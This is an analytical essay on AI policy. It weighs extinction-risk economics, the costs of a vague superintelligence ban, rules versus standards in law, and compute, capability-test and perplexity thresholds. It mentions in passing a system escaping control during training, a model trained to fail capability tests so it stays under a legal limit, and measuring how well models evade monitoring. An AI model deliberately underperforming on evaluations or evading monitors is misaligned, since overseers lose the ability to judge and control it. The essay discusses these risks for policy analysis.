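*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) estimates how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify. It considers AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in American history, but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. An average American values a year of life at about six years' consumption. A 1% annual risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead, but a 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so society should stop at once.

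As people get richer they have more to lose, so even at a 1% annual risk of extinction they eventually stop. When they stop depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, they continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster (a risk aversion of 2), they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

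In a second version, the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. With the same risk aversion of 2, AI that brings 10% growth is worth a risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite wealth raises that limit only to 7.1%, because extra wealth soon adds little to people's well-being. But if 10% growth also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%.

Jones says the 1% and 2% risks are "completely made up", and the model leaves out waiting while researchers make AI safer. Other assumptions lead to much more caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares a lot about the future gives up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible.

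### Bostrom on when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), counts the years of life people could lose by waiting. It considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years of life. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching lengthens the average life unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than 40. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

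The answer changes if the launch can be delayed. The table shows the best delay that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for a system that would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if launched today.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly safety work progresses, which is Δ*r* again. If the work achieves nothing, people die while they wait and the launch is no safer, whereas a short wait is enough if it succeeds very quickly. A ban that frightened safety researchers would lower Δ*r*.

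In the fuller versions, Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause before deployment, which Bostrom describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on development would prevent this. Bostrom makes no policy recommendation, but warns that calls for a pause could lead to regulation that slows useful applications without reducing the real risks.

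In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". A commenter on the LessWrong version complained that the paper assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that counting only living people was not the view he would endorse overall, though it might form part of a better one. The objection is serious because Bostrom's earlier work found that very long delays can be right once future generations count.

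The enormous benefits Bostrom describes come from superintelligence itself, so even a perfectly drafted ban would give them up. They are a poor measure of the harm from losing a diagnostic program. But his model gives supporters of a long ban a reason to protect medical AI. If medicine could extend lives without superintelligence, more people could live to see a later, safer launch. In one of his examples, a 90% drop in age-related decline would make a 50-year wait no deadlier than a wait of less than ten years is now. He doubts that AI just short of the most advanced kind would cut death rates quickly, because clinical trials take years. The harm from discouraging medical research today would therefore mostly appear later.

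### What scientists get from general models

The best current evidence of what people could lose in a slowdown comes from science. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists and analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly put back into research. Nearly half used it every day. These figures are self-reported, and many of the study's researchers work for Google.

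Discoveries don't increase in proportion to the time scientists save. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps much less in the laboratory. If a biologist already has more ideas than she can test, she loses less from a year without better AI than we would estimate from the hours that AI would save her.

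Exempting specialized tools from a ban wouldn't be enough to protect a biologist's work. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialized ones for tasks such as predicting protein structures. The two kinds complement each other, so a biologist who kept AlphaFold but lost the general model that writes her analysis code would still work more slowly.

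Much of this help doesn't require more powerful models. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's requests. A pause on training new models would not affect those uses, but a ban on possessing today's models could end them.

Other work does depend on the newest systems. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* names stronger frontier models as one reason AI agents have become useful in science. A ban's sponsors would have trouble exempting such agents, because an agent that can do original work in biology may well be able to do original AI research too. Losing these agents' discoveries could be justified, but the loss belongs in *B*.

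### Who stops and who carries on

Whether a vague ban deters a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the chance of punishment, as in the earlier formula, rather than on how dangerous the work is. The ban can therefore stop a careful company while a less careful one continues the same work. Suppose two companies have identical $10 million projects and face the same $1 billion penalty. One hires good lawyers, who put the risk at 2%, so it expects to lose $20 million and gives up the project. The other guesses 0.1%, expects to lose only $1 million, and carries on.

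A project worth $5 billion would go ahead under either estimate, unless the threat of prison deterred its staff. Universities and hospitals are easier to deter because they have public funding and cautious compliance offices. The scientists who dropped Chinese partners without being investigated behaved in much the same way.

Lord Markham made an international version of this argument in the Hansard debate. He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence than about the West building it, and thought a one-sided moratorium would constrain the West. A terrorist group is an unlikely rival. PauseAI argues that non-state groups could hardly gather enough computing power in secret, and that governments can track chip sales. PauseAI wants a treaty because hostile governments are a more plausible danger.

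PauseAI also argues that it wouldn't matter if a pause let less safety-minded companies catch up with the current leaders, because the pause would last until developers could prove their systems safe. That is reasonable if the pause applies to everyone, but fear of an unclear law deters only the people who feel it.

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms "would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", leaving the police to deal with the rest. They offer no data for this figure, but their argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Reckless developers borrow ideas from careful ones and hire their students, so discouraging careful developers can slow reckless ones too. But this effect may be limited if the law mostly deters universities. Such a law wouldn't have prevented Yudkowsky and Soares's own example of a dangerous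 breakthrough, the 2017 paper behind today's language models, which came from Google.

Their figure also assumes that publishing is clearly illegal. A retailer or hospital that gives up AI work because the law is unclear would not have published a better training algorithm anyway, so its withdrawal contributes almost nothing to Δ*r*.

### Protective work and dangerous work

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to the ones that protect against them. This is a better test than overall speed because what matters is which kind arrives first.

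Suppose an uncontrollable system is five years away and a reliable way to control it is six years away. A ban that delays both by a year leaves the world just as exposed, because the control method still arrives a year after the system. A ban that delays the system by three years and the control method by one would put the control method a year ahead. But if the leading laboratories lost only three months while safety researchers lost two years because they feared breaking the ban, the control method would arrive almost three years after the system.

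The protective work includes more than AI safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that safe AI could help prevent other catastrophes. Vaccine design and network defense are obvious candidates, and an unclear ban could discourage both.

MIRI lists programming, AI research and human psychology among the subjects likely to make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. Both 2026 texts rightly restrict automated AI research and some deception or manipulation, but they also cover network-testing agents and some safety experiments. Even with those losses, a clear ban on automated AI research, properly enforced against the leading laboratories, would probably improve the balance between protective and dangerous work. The leading laboratories also do a lot of safety research, though, so stopping them would slow some protective work. Unclear wording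 would probably worsen the balance, because the additional fear it creates falls more heavily on universities and nonprofits than on companies with large legal departments.

Governments can also improve the balance by speeding up protection. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases considered, even without counting future generations. That money would be hard to spend well if researchers were afraid to do the work.

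### Asking for a slowdown openly

People who defend a ban as narrow while privately hoping it slows all AI progress avoid having to win the argument for a general slowdown, as supporters of an open pause would. If a hospital loses a useful model as a result, its staff never get to question whether the loss is worthwhile, because nobody officially proposed it.

This criticism applies to people who promise that the aim is not to slow AI down, as the Statement's organizers did at its launch, and who are then unconcerned when ordinary research suffers. It doesn't apply to MIRI or PauseAI, which are open about what they want, or to the pause in the American bill, which Sanders and Casar listed directly below the ban in their summary.

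Supporters can answer that no law has exactly the effects its sponsors describe. PauseAI expects its lobbying to have "vaguely directional effects" and promises to be clear about its aims. In Eevee (2024), *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, the commenter Marcus Abramovitch notes that nearly all regulation slows AI down, but he takes this as a reason against a bare pause, since compulsory safety tests or a register of chips would also slow progress and bring some further benefit.

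Supporters can add that losing a few projects matters little when human survival is at stake. Given the one-in-8,000 figure, that argument is strong when a slowdown really does reduce the risk. They can also make it in public, and the polls suggest that many voters would listen, although most chose safety standards over a ban when offered both. A pause adopted because the public accepted that argument could survive a court ruling that clarified the law, while a slowdown caused by confusion would end as soon as people understood what they were allowed to do.

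## Rules or standards as the form of a ban

How soon people understand what a ban allows depends partly on when someone decides what it covers. Legislators can decide in advance by passing a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or leave the decision to a court by passing a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions.

### What each form costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards and who bears those costs. A rule usually costs more to write because the drafters have to study the conduct and decide what to forbid before anyone acts. A standard usually costs more to interpret and apply because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to study the conduct because the drafters didn't.

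Suppose legislators would need $30 million of expert work to write a rule specifying exactly which AI projects are forbidden, but only $1 million to draft a general standard. A lawyer charges a developer $5,000 to check a project against the rule and $50,000 for an opinion on the standard. There is one trial, which costs $1 million under the rule or $5 million under the standard. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars.

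| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | 30 | 1 |
| Advice for 100 developers | 0.5 | 5 |
| One trial | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 31.5 | 11 |
| Total if 2,000 developers need advice | 41 | 106 |

The standard and the rule cost the same at about 560 developers. The standard is far cheaper with 100 developers but costs more than twice as much as the rule with 2,000, so rules suit conduct that happens often.

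Rules also suit cases that are much alike. If the 2,000 projects differed in ways that mattered, the drafters would have to study thousands of situations in advance, including many that would never arise. If that raised the cost of writing the rule to $150 million, the standard would once again be cheaper than the rule.

The cost of legal advice also affects how people behave. A university group with a budget of $20,000 can't buy a $50,000 legal opinion, so it either guesses whether the ban covers its work or gives up the work. Kaplow concluded that when people can learn cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard that a court will interpret later.

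Kaplow treated the common complaint that rules are too blunt as a separate question about how detailed a law is. The "No wheels" sign in the park is overbroad because it is simple. A longer sign could ban motor vehicles and exempt powered wheelchairs, and it would still be a rule. But somebody would have to think of the exceptions in advance, and every visitor would have to read them.

### A rare event with many people watching the line

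In the example, whether a rule or a standard is better depends on how many people need legal advice, and that depends on how much the ban covers. This matters even though somebody might build superintelligence only once, which seems to favor a standard. If the ban covered only superintelligence itself, perhaps a dozen laboratories would need a lawyer, and a standard would burden everyone else very little. The precursor provisions of the 2026 texts also cover university groups and security firms, and those of the American bill may cover retailers. A ban that broad needs rules, yet both texts rely heavily on phrases such as "greatly accelerate" and "substantial risk".

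The number of opinions could grow. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Unless those countries adopt the same wording, a company that operates in several of them will need advice on each country's standard.

Fast-changing technology makes rules more expensive because drafters have to keep rewriting them. If the $30 million study had to be repeated every year, a rule would be hard to justify for 100 developers. It would still be cheaper than a standard for 2,000 developers, provided they also needed new advice every year.

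The most serious problem with a standard is that a court may apply it too late. Ball conceded that lawsuits have this problem in Cognitive Revolution's recording of the Tegmark debate. If a company's model helped somebody start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover only a small part of their losses. He said liability would not help at all if everyone died.

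A criminal standard can apply earlier, since prosecutors could charge a laboratory with reckless training before anything went wrong. But they would first have to find out about the training, and a trial can take years. Courts can also order people to stop. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt frontier AI development under California's general law against unfair business practices.

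### How chemists got around a list

US drug law shows how people evade a rule and how a standard can cover what the rule misses. The Controlled Substances Act lists forbidden drugs by name. In the early 1980s, underground chemists made slightly altered versions of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, that were not on the list. By the time officials added one version, the chemists could be selling another.

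In 1986 Congress responded with a ban on "analogues". A substance generally counts as an analogue if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a tightly restricted drug and it has, or the seller claims it has, a substantially similar effect on the nervous system. "Substantially similar" has no set definition, and chemists disagree about what it means. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one compound.

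The law has nevertheless lasted for 40 years, partly because it covers only substances intended for human consumption. A university chemist who makes a close relative of fentanyl to study how it binds to cells doesn't have to worry about how similar the two are, as long as nobody intends to take it. ControlAI's draft, by contrast, would require courts to disregard the benefits a developer intended.

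### When a criminal law is too vague

The US Constitution limits how vague a criminal standard can be. Courts will strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily.

The Supreme Court set out both concerns in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside a school and was convicted under a city ban on noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" classes. The Court admitted that the words "tends to disturb" might have troubled it, but it upheld the ban because it expected Illinois courts to read them as covering only actual or imminent disruption.

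In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a law that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court upheld this law too, and its reasons matter for AI companies. The Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can study the law and ask officials about it, and less when the penalty is criminal. A requirement that the offender acted knowingly or intentionally makes up for some vagueness. A company that challenges an entire law before anyone enforces it generally has to show that the law is vague in every application, unless the law restricts constitutionally protected conduct such as speech.

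In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law as too vague. The law imposed a sentence of at least 15 years on people convicted of illegally having a gun after three violent felonies, and the clause at issue counted any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another" as a violent felony. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was and decide how much danger was enough. The Court had already tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases. It also said that a law can be too vague even if it clearly covers some conduct. However, it saw no general problem with laws under which a jury decides whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

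Eight days earlier, the Court had been more favorable to the drug analogue law in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", stimulants that imitate illegal drugs. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he couldn't name it, or that he knew what the substance was and which features made it an analogue, even if he didn't know it was illegal. The Court said that this requirement reduced any concern about vagueness.

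### "Could lead to" in court

No court has considered the American bill, so these cases support only a prediction of how a court would rule on its precursor clause. A court would probably rule differently on the two readings of "could lead to".

If prosecutors must show that a particular system could lead to superintelligence, the bill would punish today's AI "for what tomorrow's AI might do", in the words of Reason's headline. The clause would then resemble the one in *Johnson*, since a jury would have to estimate a probability without being told how high it must be. The government could answer that the jury would be judging a real system rather than an imaginary typical crime. But a judge can consult a record of injuries from burglaries. Nobody has ever seen a system lead to superintelligence, so expert witnesses would be arguing over forecasts. Some judges would probably not accept a 20-year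 sentence on that basis.

If a banned trait is enough by itself, the clause is much less vague, although people would still argue about what "uplift" and "greatly accelerate" mean. Courts often interpret an ambiguous law in a way that avoids a constitutional problem. A court that did so here would save the clause by choosing the reading that covers more harmless software. The void-for-vagueness doctrine would not protect that software, because Congress can make a clear law as broad as it likes unless the law violates another constitutional right.

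Free speech is the most likely such right. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a researcher who publishes a training method has a better First Amendment argument than a company that runs one.

The bill's mental-state requirement would only partly help the government. In *McFadden*, the seller had to know either the substance's legal status or the facts that made it illegal to be convicted. But a laboratory can be reckless without knowing that its model has a banned trait, and if the trait is poorly defined, it is hard to say what risk the laboratory ignored.

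An early challenge to the whole clause would probably fail, because a company that deliberately builds an agent to automate AI research is clearly covered. Developers whose work is less clearly covered could win later, after prosecutors had charged them, but that would do little to reassure a university deciding whether to approve a project. The ban's supporters also have reason to worry, because a court that voided the clause would leave a gap that only Congress could fill.

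British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions. If a court could not interpret ControlAI's draft in a way that met this requirement, it could only declare the draft incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to respond.

### Letting a minister fill in the details

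A legislature can also pass a standard and have officials turn parts of it into rules. The American bill partly takes this approach, since Sanders and Casar promised that the new agency would establish "clear rules and model review processes". The British draft sets out the process in more detail.

Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary must issue regulations that specify the precursor skills and prescribe the precautions developers must take. Most regulations would become law unless Parliament objected, which is much faster than passing a new Act. Before prescribing any precautions, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a written assessment that covers four points:

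- the threats that the precautions address, and how ordinary AI development could bring them about
- how each precaution would reduce the risk
- the evidence that the precautions are adequate when taken together
- the evidence that they do not restrict more than those threats require

The last point matters most for spillover, because a minister who wanted every developer to filter chemistry out of training data would have to explain why a company that makes translation software should do it. Critics could then challenge that explanation, but they have none to challenge when a drafter writes a broad clause. The minister must also review the assessment at least every six months. That should keep the precautions up to date, but a company would face about four reviews during a two-year project.

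The draft adds rules but keeps the standard. The Home Secretary may publish thresholds for a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, but these count as evidence, "not conclusive evidence". A court judging recklessness must also consider whether the developer took adequate precautions beyond the prescribed ones. A developer could spend millions following the regulations and still have to guess what else a court would expect. Kaplow's framework suggests this combination is expensive, because the government pays to write rules and developers still pay for legal advice about the standard.

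Parliament could fix this by making compliance with the regulations conclusive for low-risk developers. It could also delay the offenses from taking effect until the regulations are ready, since the draft sets no deadline for the precautions.

Two other powers deal with the risk that a court would act too late. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice ordering a developer to stop a named activity if the developer seems likely to break the law and the activity could contribute to superintelligence. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer has broken no law. Before issuing an emergency direction, the Home Secretary would have to consider its effect on lawful activities and whether a milder measure would work. The clause on suspension notices does not require this or limit how long a notice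 can last.

The recipient of such an order knows exactly what to stop, but developers are left uncertain about whether they will receive one. A government that used these orders sparingly and published its reasons could probably protect the public while burdening ordinary developers less than a broad criminal offense would.

### Approval before release, or before development

Tegmark's alternative is to require prior approval, as is done for medicines. He says this removes the need to define superintelligence. His main example is thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He argues that banning medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would have been a poor response, since the next drug might damage the kidneys instead. He thinks it is better to make the company test for side effects and have independent experts weigh the results.

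Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA examiner, refused to approve it. Kelsey was initially worried about nerve damage in the people who took it, so the approval system prevented a disaster that nobody had defined or predicted. This history supports Tegmark's case better than the version he told Ball, in which the drug harmed more than 100,000 American babies.

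Under a criminal ban, a developer who is unsure whether a project is allowed must either risk prison or give it up. An approval system lets the developer apply and get an answer, though the answer may come slowly, as it did for the pioneers of new medical devices.

But the law still has to say who must apply. A requirement that covered all software would overwhelm the regulator with applications for spreadsheets and games. Tegmark proposes sorting AI into classes by plausible harm, as governments do with drugs. A program that translates English into Japanese would face very light requirements, and an advanced system for designing DNA would face heavy ones. Somebody would have to define the classes, and general-purpose models would be the hardest to place because one model can do both jobs. The difficulty remains, but it is smaller than before because a mistake leads to the wrong amount of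 paperwork rather than a prison sentence.

The FDA also approves medicines before companies sell them, after years of development. That would be too late for a system that might escape control during training. Tegmark's other example, nuclear reactors, is a closer match because a company needs permission before it builds one. He said the company must first show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, though the US regulator treats a figure like this as a safety goal, not a fixed legal limit. Reactor engineers can estimate such risks because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, and Tegmark accepts that no company could make the case yet. His approval system would therefore work as a ban on superintelligence for now, and he would be content to wait 20 years.

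Ball doubts that officials could define a safe general-purpose model. He said aviation regulators check that a plane's parts meet particular requirements, such as the composition of a turbine blade, and don't ask anyone to prove that the plane will never crash. A regulator for general AI would have no such requirements to start from.

Ball also argued that approval systems preserve their designers' assumptions. The FDA built its system around large trials that measure a drug's average effect. Scientists now know that cancers can differ greatly between patients, and a treatment made for one patient fits badly into that system. The companies that run the trials have no reason to want it changed. Ball still supports testing drugs before people take them. His point is that an approval system has serious drawbacks, which its supporters have to justify.

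### Ball's case for waiting

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, Ball explained why he would put off ambitious rules until the form of the problem is clear. His best example is a model that can keep learning new skills after its release. Developers might do this by giving the model a much larger working memory, in which case it could be governed much like today's models. Or they might let it rewrite its own parameters as it works. A law that relied on testing models before release would then miss whatever the model learned afterward. Ball didn't want legislators to commit to an approach before they knew which method would succeed.

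He was equally unsure about open models. They might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, or they might be a terrible idea. A law passed now could settle the question by accident, and "regulation invites path dependency". He would need to be more than 60% or 70% confident in a forecast before using it to impose a policy on everyone else.

Ball makes an exception for threats that are already well understood. Experts are practically certain that a large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so governments were right to develop replacements before anyone had built one. He would also act early on biological and computer security. In the debate with Tegmark, he preferred to regulate physical bottlenecks, for example by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. That approach doesn't require a definition of superintelligence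 or restrict AI developers, but it would do little about a system that acts through computers.

Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, replied that legislators who wait for a clear picture may miss the deadline. They may never get a clear picture, since AI keeps changing. If they pass a law early, they can at least see how it works and improve it.

Ball's record partly supports both of them. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he wasn't convinced that models would soon pose catastrophic risks. OpenAI then released o1-preview, a model that reasoned through problems step by step, and he changed his mind within weeks. He later supported the milder SB 53 and noted that no disaster that SB 1047 would have prevented had occurred in the meantime. But SB 53 took effect more than 15 months after o1-preview appeared. A law that banned some kinds of AI development would probably take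 longer, so legislators who want one in time would have to start before the evidence convinces people like Ball.

Legislators might not have to start with superintelligence. Ball told Wiblin that automated AI research was "definitely not science fiction" and had already sped up considerably. He expected shortages of computing power and big new ideas to keep it from accelerating out of control, at least for some years. Even so, by his own test this part of the problem is more concrete than the rest, and legislators have a better chance of writing a workable rule for it than for a system nobody has seen.

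## Narrower definitions of what is banned

A workable rule has to be based on something people can measure, preferably before they start work. But the quantities that are easiest to know in advance are poor predictors of how dangerous a model will be.

### Counting operations

Developers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

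Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is under the American bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on the same data takes 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over it. Developers can calculate this before they rent any chips. A university model with one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens takes only 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit, so its developers don't need a lawyer to tell them whether the limit applies.

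Deciding where to set the limit is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, only four of which set a threshold. The four are MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; a plan by Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI; and a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

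| Plan | Training banned above | Approval or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | No threshold |
| Miotti | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |

The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The 70-billion-parameter model would be legal under three of the plans but would exceed MIRI's limit by a factor of about six. Under MIRI's limit, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could have only about 11 billion parameters. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

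MIRI's draft has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for post-training, the training a model gets after its main run. Inspectors would also check that developers use only approved techniques for training that takes between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A university group that wanted to test a new method by training a one-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so it would have to use an approved method instead or shrink the experiment.

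### Why a compute limit goes out of date

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a system that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would need about 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, and a limit fixed at today's figure would no longer stop it.

Legislators could keep lowering the limit, and Aguirre would let an international agency do so, but a lower limit covers more harmless work. If the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold fell as fast as the cost of training, it would cover the university's small model in about nine years at the slow rate and in about two and a half at the fast one. People could plan around a schedule published in advance, but an agency that could lower the limit at any time would bring back some of the uncertainty that the number was meant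 to remove.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a limit on computing power might also slow the efficiency gains that undermine it. This helps only if the best ideas need large experiments.

Another gap is computation after training, which none of the existing legal thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) cover. Developers can make a model perform better by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. The paper gives the example of an ability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that does this extra work. A 10<sup>25</sup> limit would ban the first model but not the second. Developers can also stay under a threshold by reusing parts of existing models, expanding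 a smaller model or fine-tuning one (training it a little further for a particular purpose). Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of training compute and of the computation used to run the model, with a weight for each. With equal weights, a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations that uses 10<sup>13</sup> on each answer scores 26 + 13 = 39, as does a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> that uses 10<sup>15</sup>. A limit on this score would cover models that make up for less training with more computation per answer, but developers don't know how much computation their customers will pay for. A rich customer could push a lawful model over the limit by paying for more computation per answer.

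Aguirre would also cap processing speed at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, and Miotti at 10<sup>19</sup>. Aguirre's cap is roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The owner of a data center knows its speed in advance, and a speed cap covers running a model as well as training it. But a popular chatbot that answers millions of harmless questions at once might exceed the cap, depending on whether the law counts its copies together.

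### Testing what a model can do

Regulators could test abilities directly, for example by giving a model 1,000 tasks and banning it if it beats leading experts at 950 of them. Such a test is closer to what people fear than a count of training operations. But the developer learns the result only after training, when the system the law was supposed to prevent may already exist. The score also depends on how long testers let the model work and how skillfully they prompt it, so a model could be legal in March and banned in June without any change to its parameters. A developer could also train a model to fail some of the tasks to stay under the limit.

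A test based on how many things a model does well would cover a harmless research assistant with enough skills, but not a model that was only good at designing pathogens.

Aguirre instead sees the main danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. AlphaFold is superhuman at only one task. A self-driving car acts on its own but can't do unrelated tasks, such as drafting a contract. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent, but it doesn't act without instructions. These systems are much easier to control than one that combines all three traits.

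This definition would ban fewer harmless programs than one based on any one of the three traits. But a programmer can easily add autonomy by running a chatbot in a loop, so that each answer becomes the next instruction, and the company that trained the chatbot may never find out. Commercial coding agents already have all three traits to some degree, so legislators would still have to decide how much of each is too much. Their decision could ban an agent that books appointments, reads patient records and orders tests for a hospital. The pathogen designer isn't general, so the definition wouldn't cover it.

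### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for comparing models by perplexity, a measure that doesn't involve any tasks. It captures how well a model, before the later stages of its training, predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

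GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). With natural logarithms, this means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 reached 0.91 (40%), and a model at about 0.76 (47%) began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

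A perplexity limit, unlike a compute limit, doesn't weaken when training gets cheaper, because a more efficient algorithm brings the developer to the limit sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks it is "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers can forecast the loss from smaller runs and watch it fall during training, so they could stop before reaching the limit. Few universities or start-ups could afford to get near 0.70.

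Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. The most serious is that loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these examples alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index:

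| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the post's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path."

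Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. Dividing the passage into 130 tokens gives a loss per token of 0.90, while dividing it into 180 gives 0.65, which is already past Pachocki's range. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this wasn't hard, and measuring loss per character would do it. But each company also tests its models on its own private code. A regulator would need one test for all companies, kept secret because developers could train their models on a published one.

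These objections are strong enough to rule out a law based on perplexity alone, but perplexity may still be useful. Pachocki never proposed using it alone, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Limits on self-improvement

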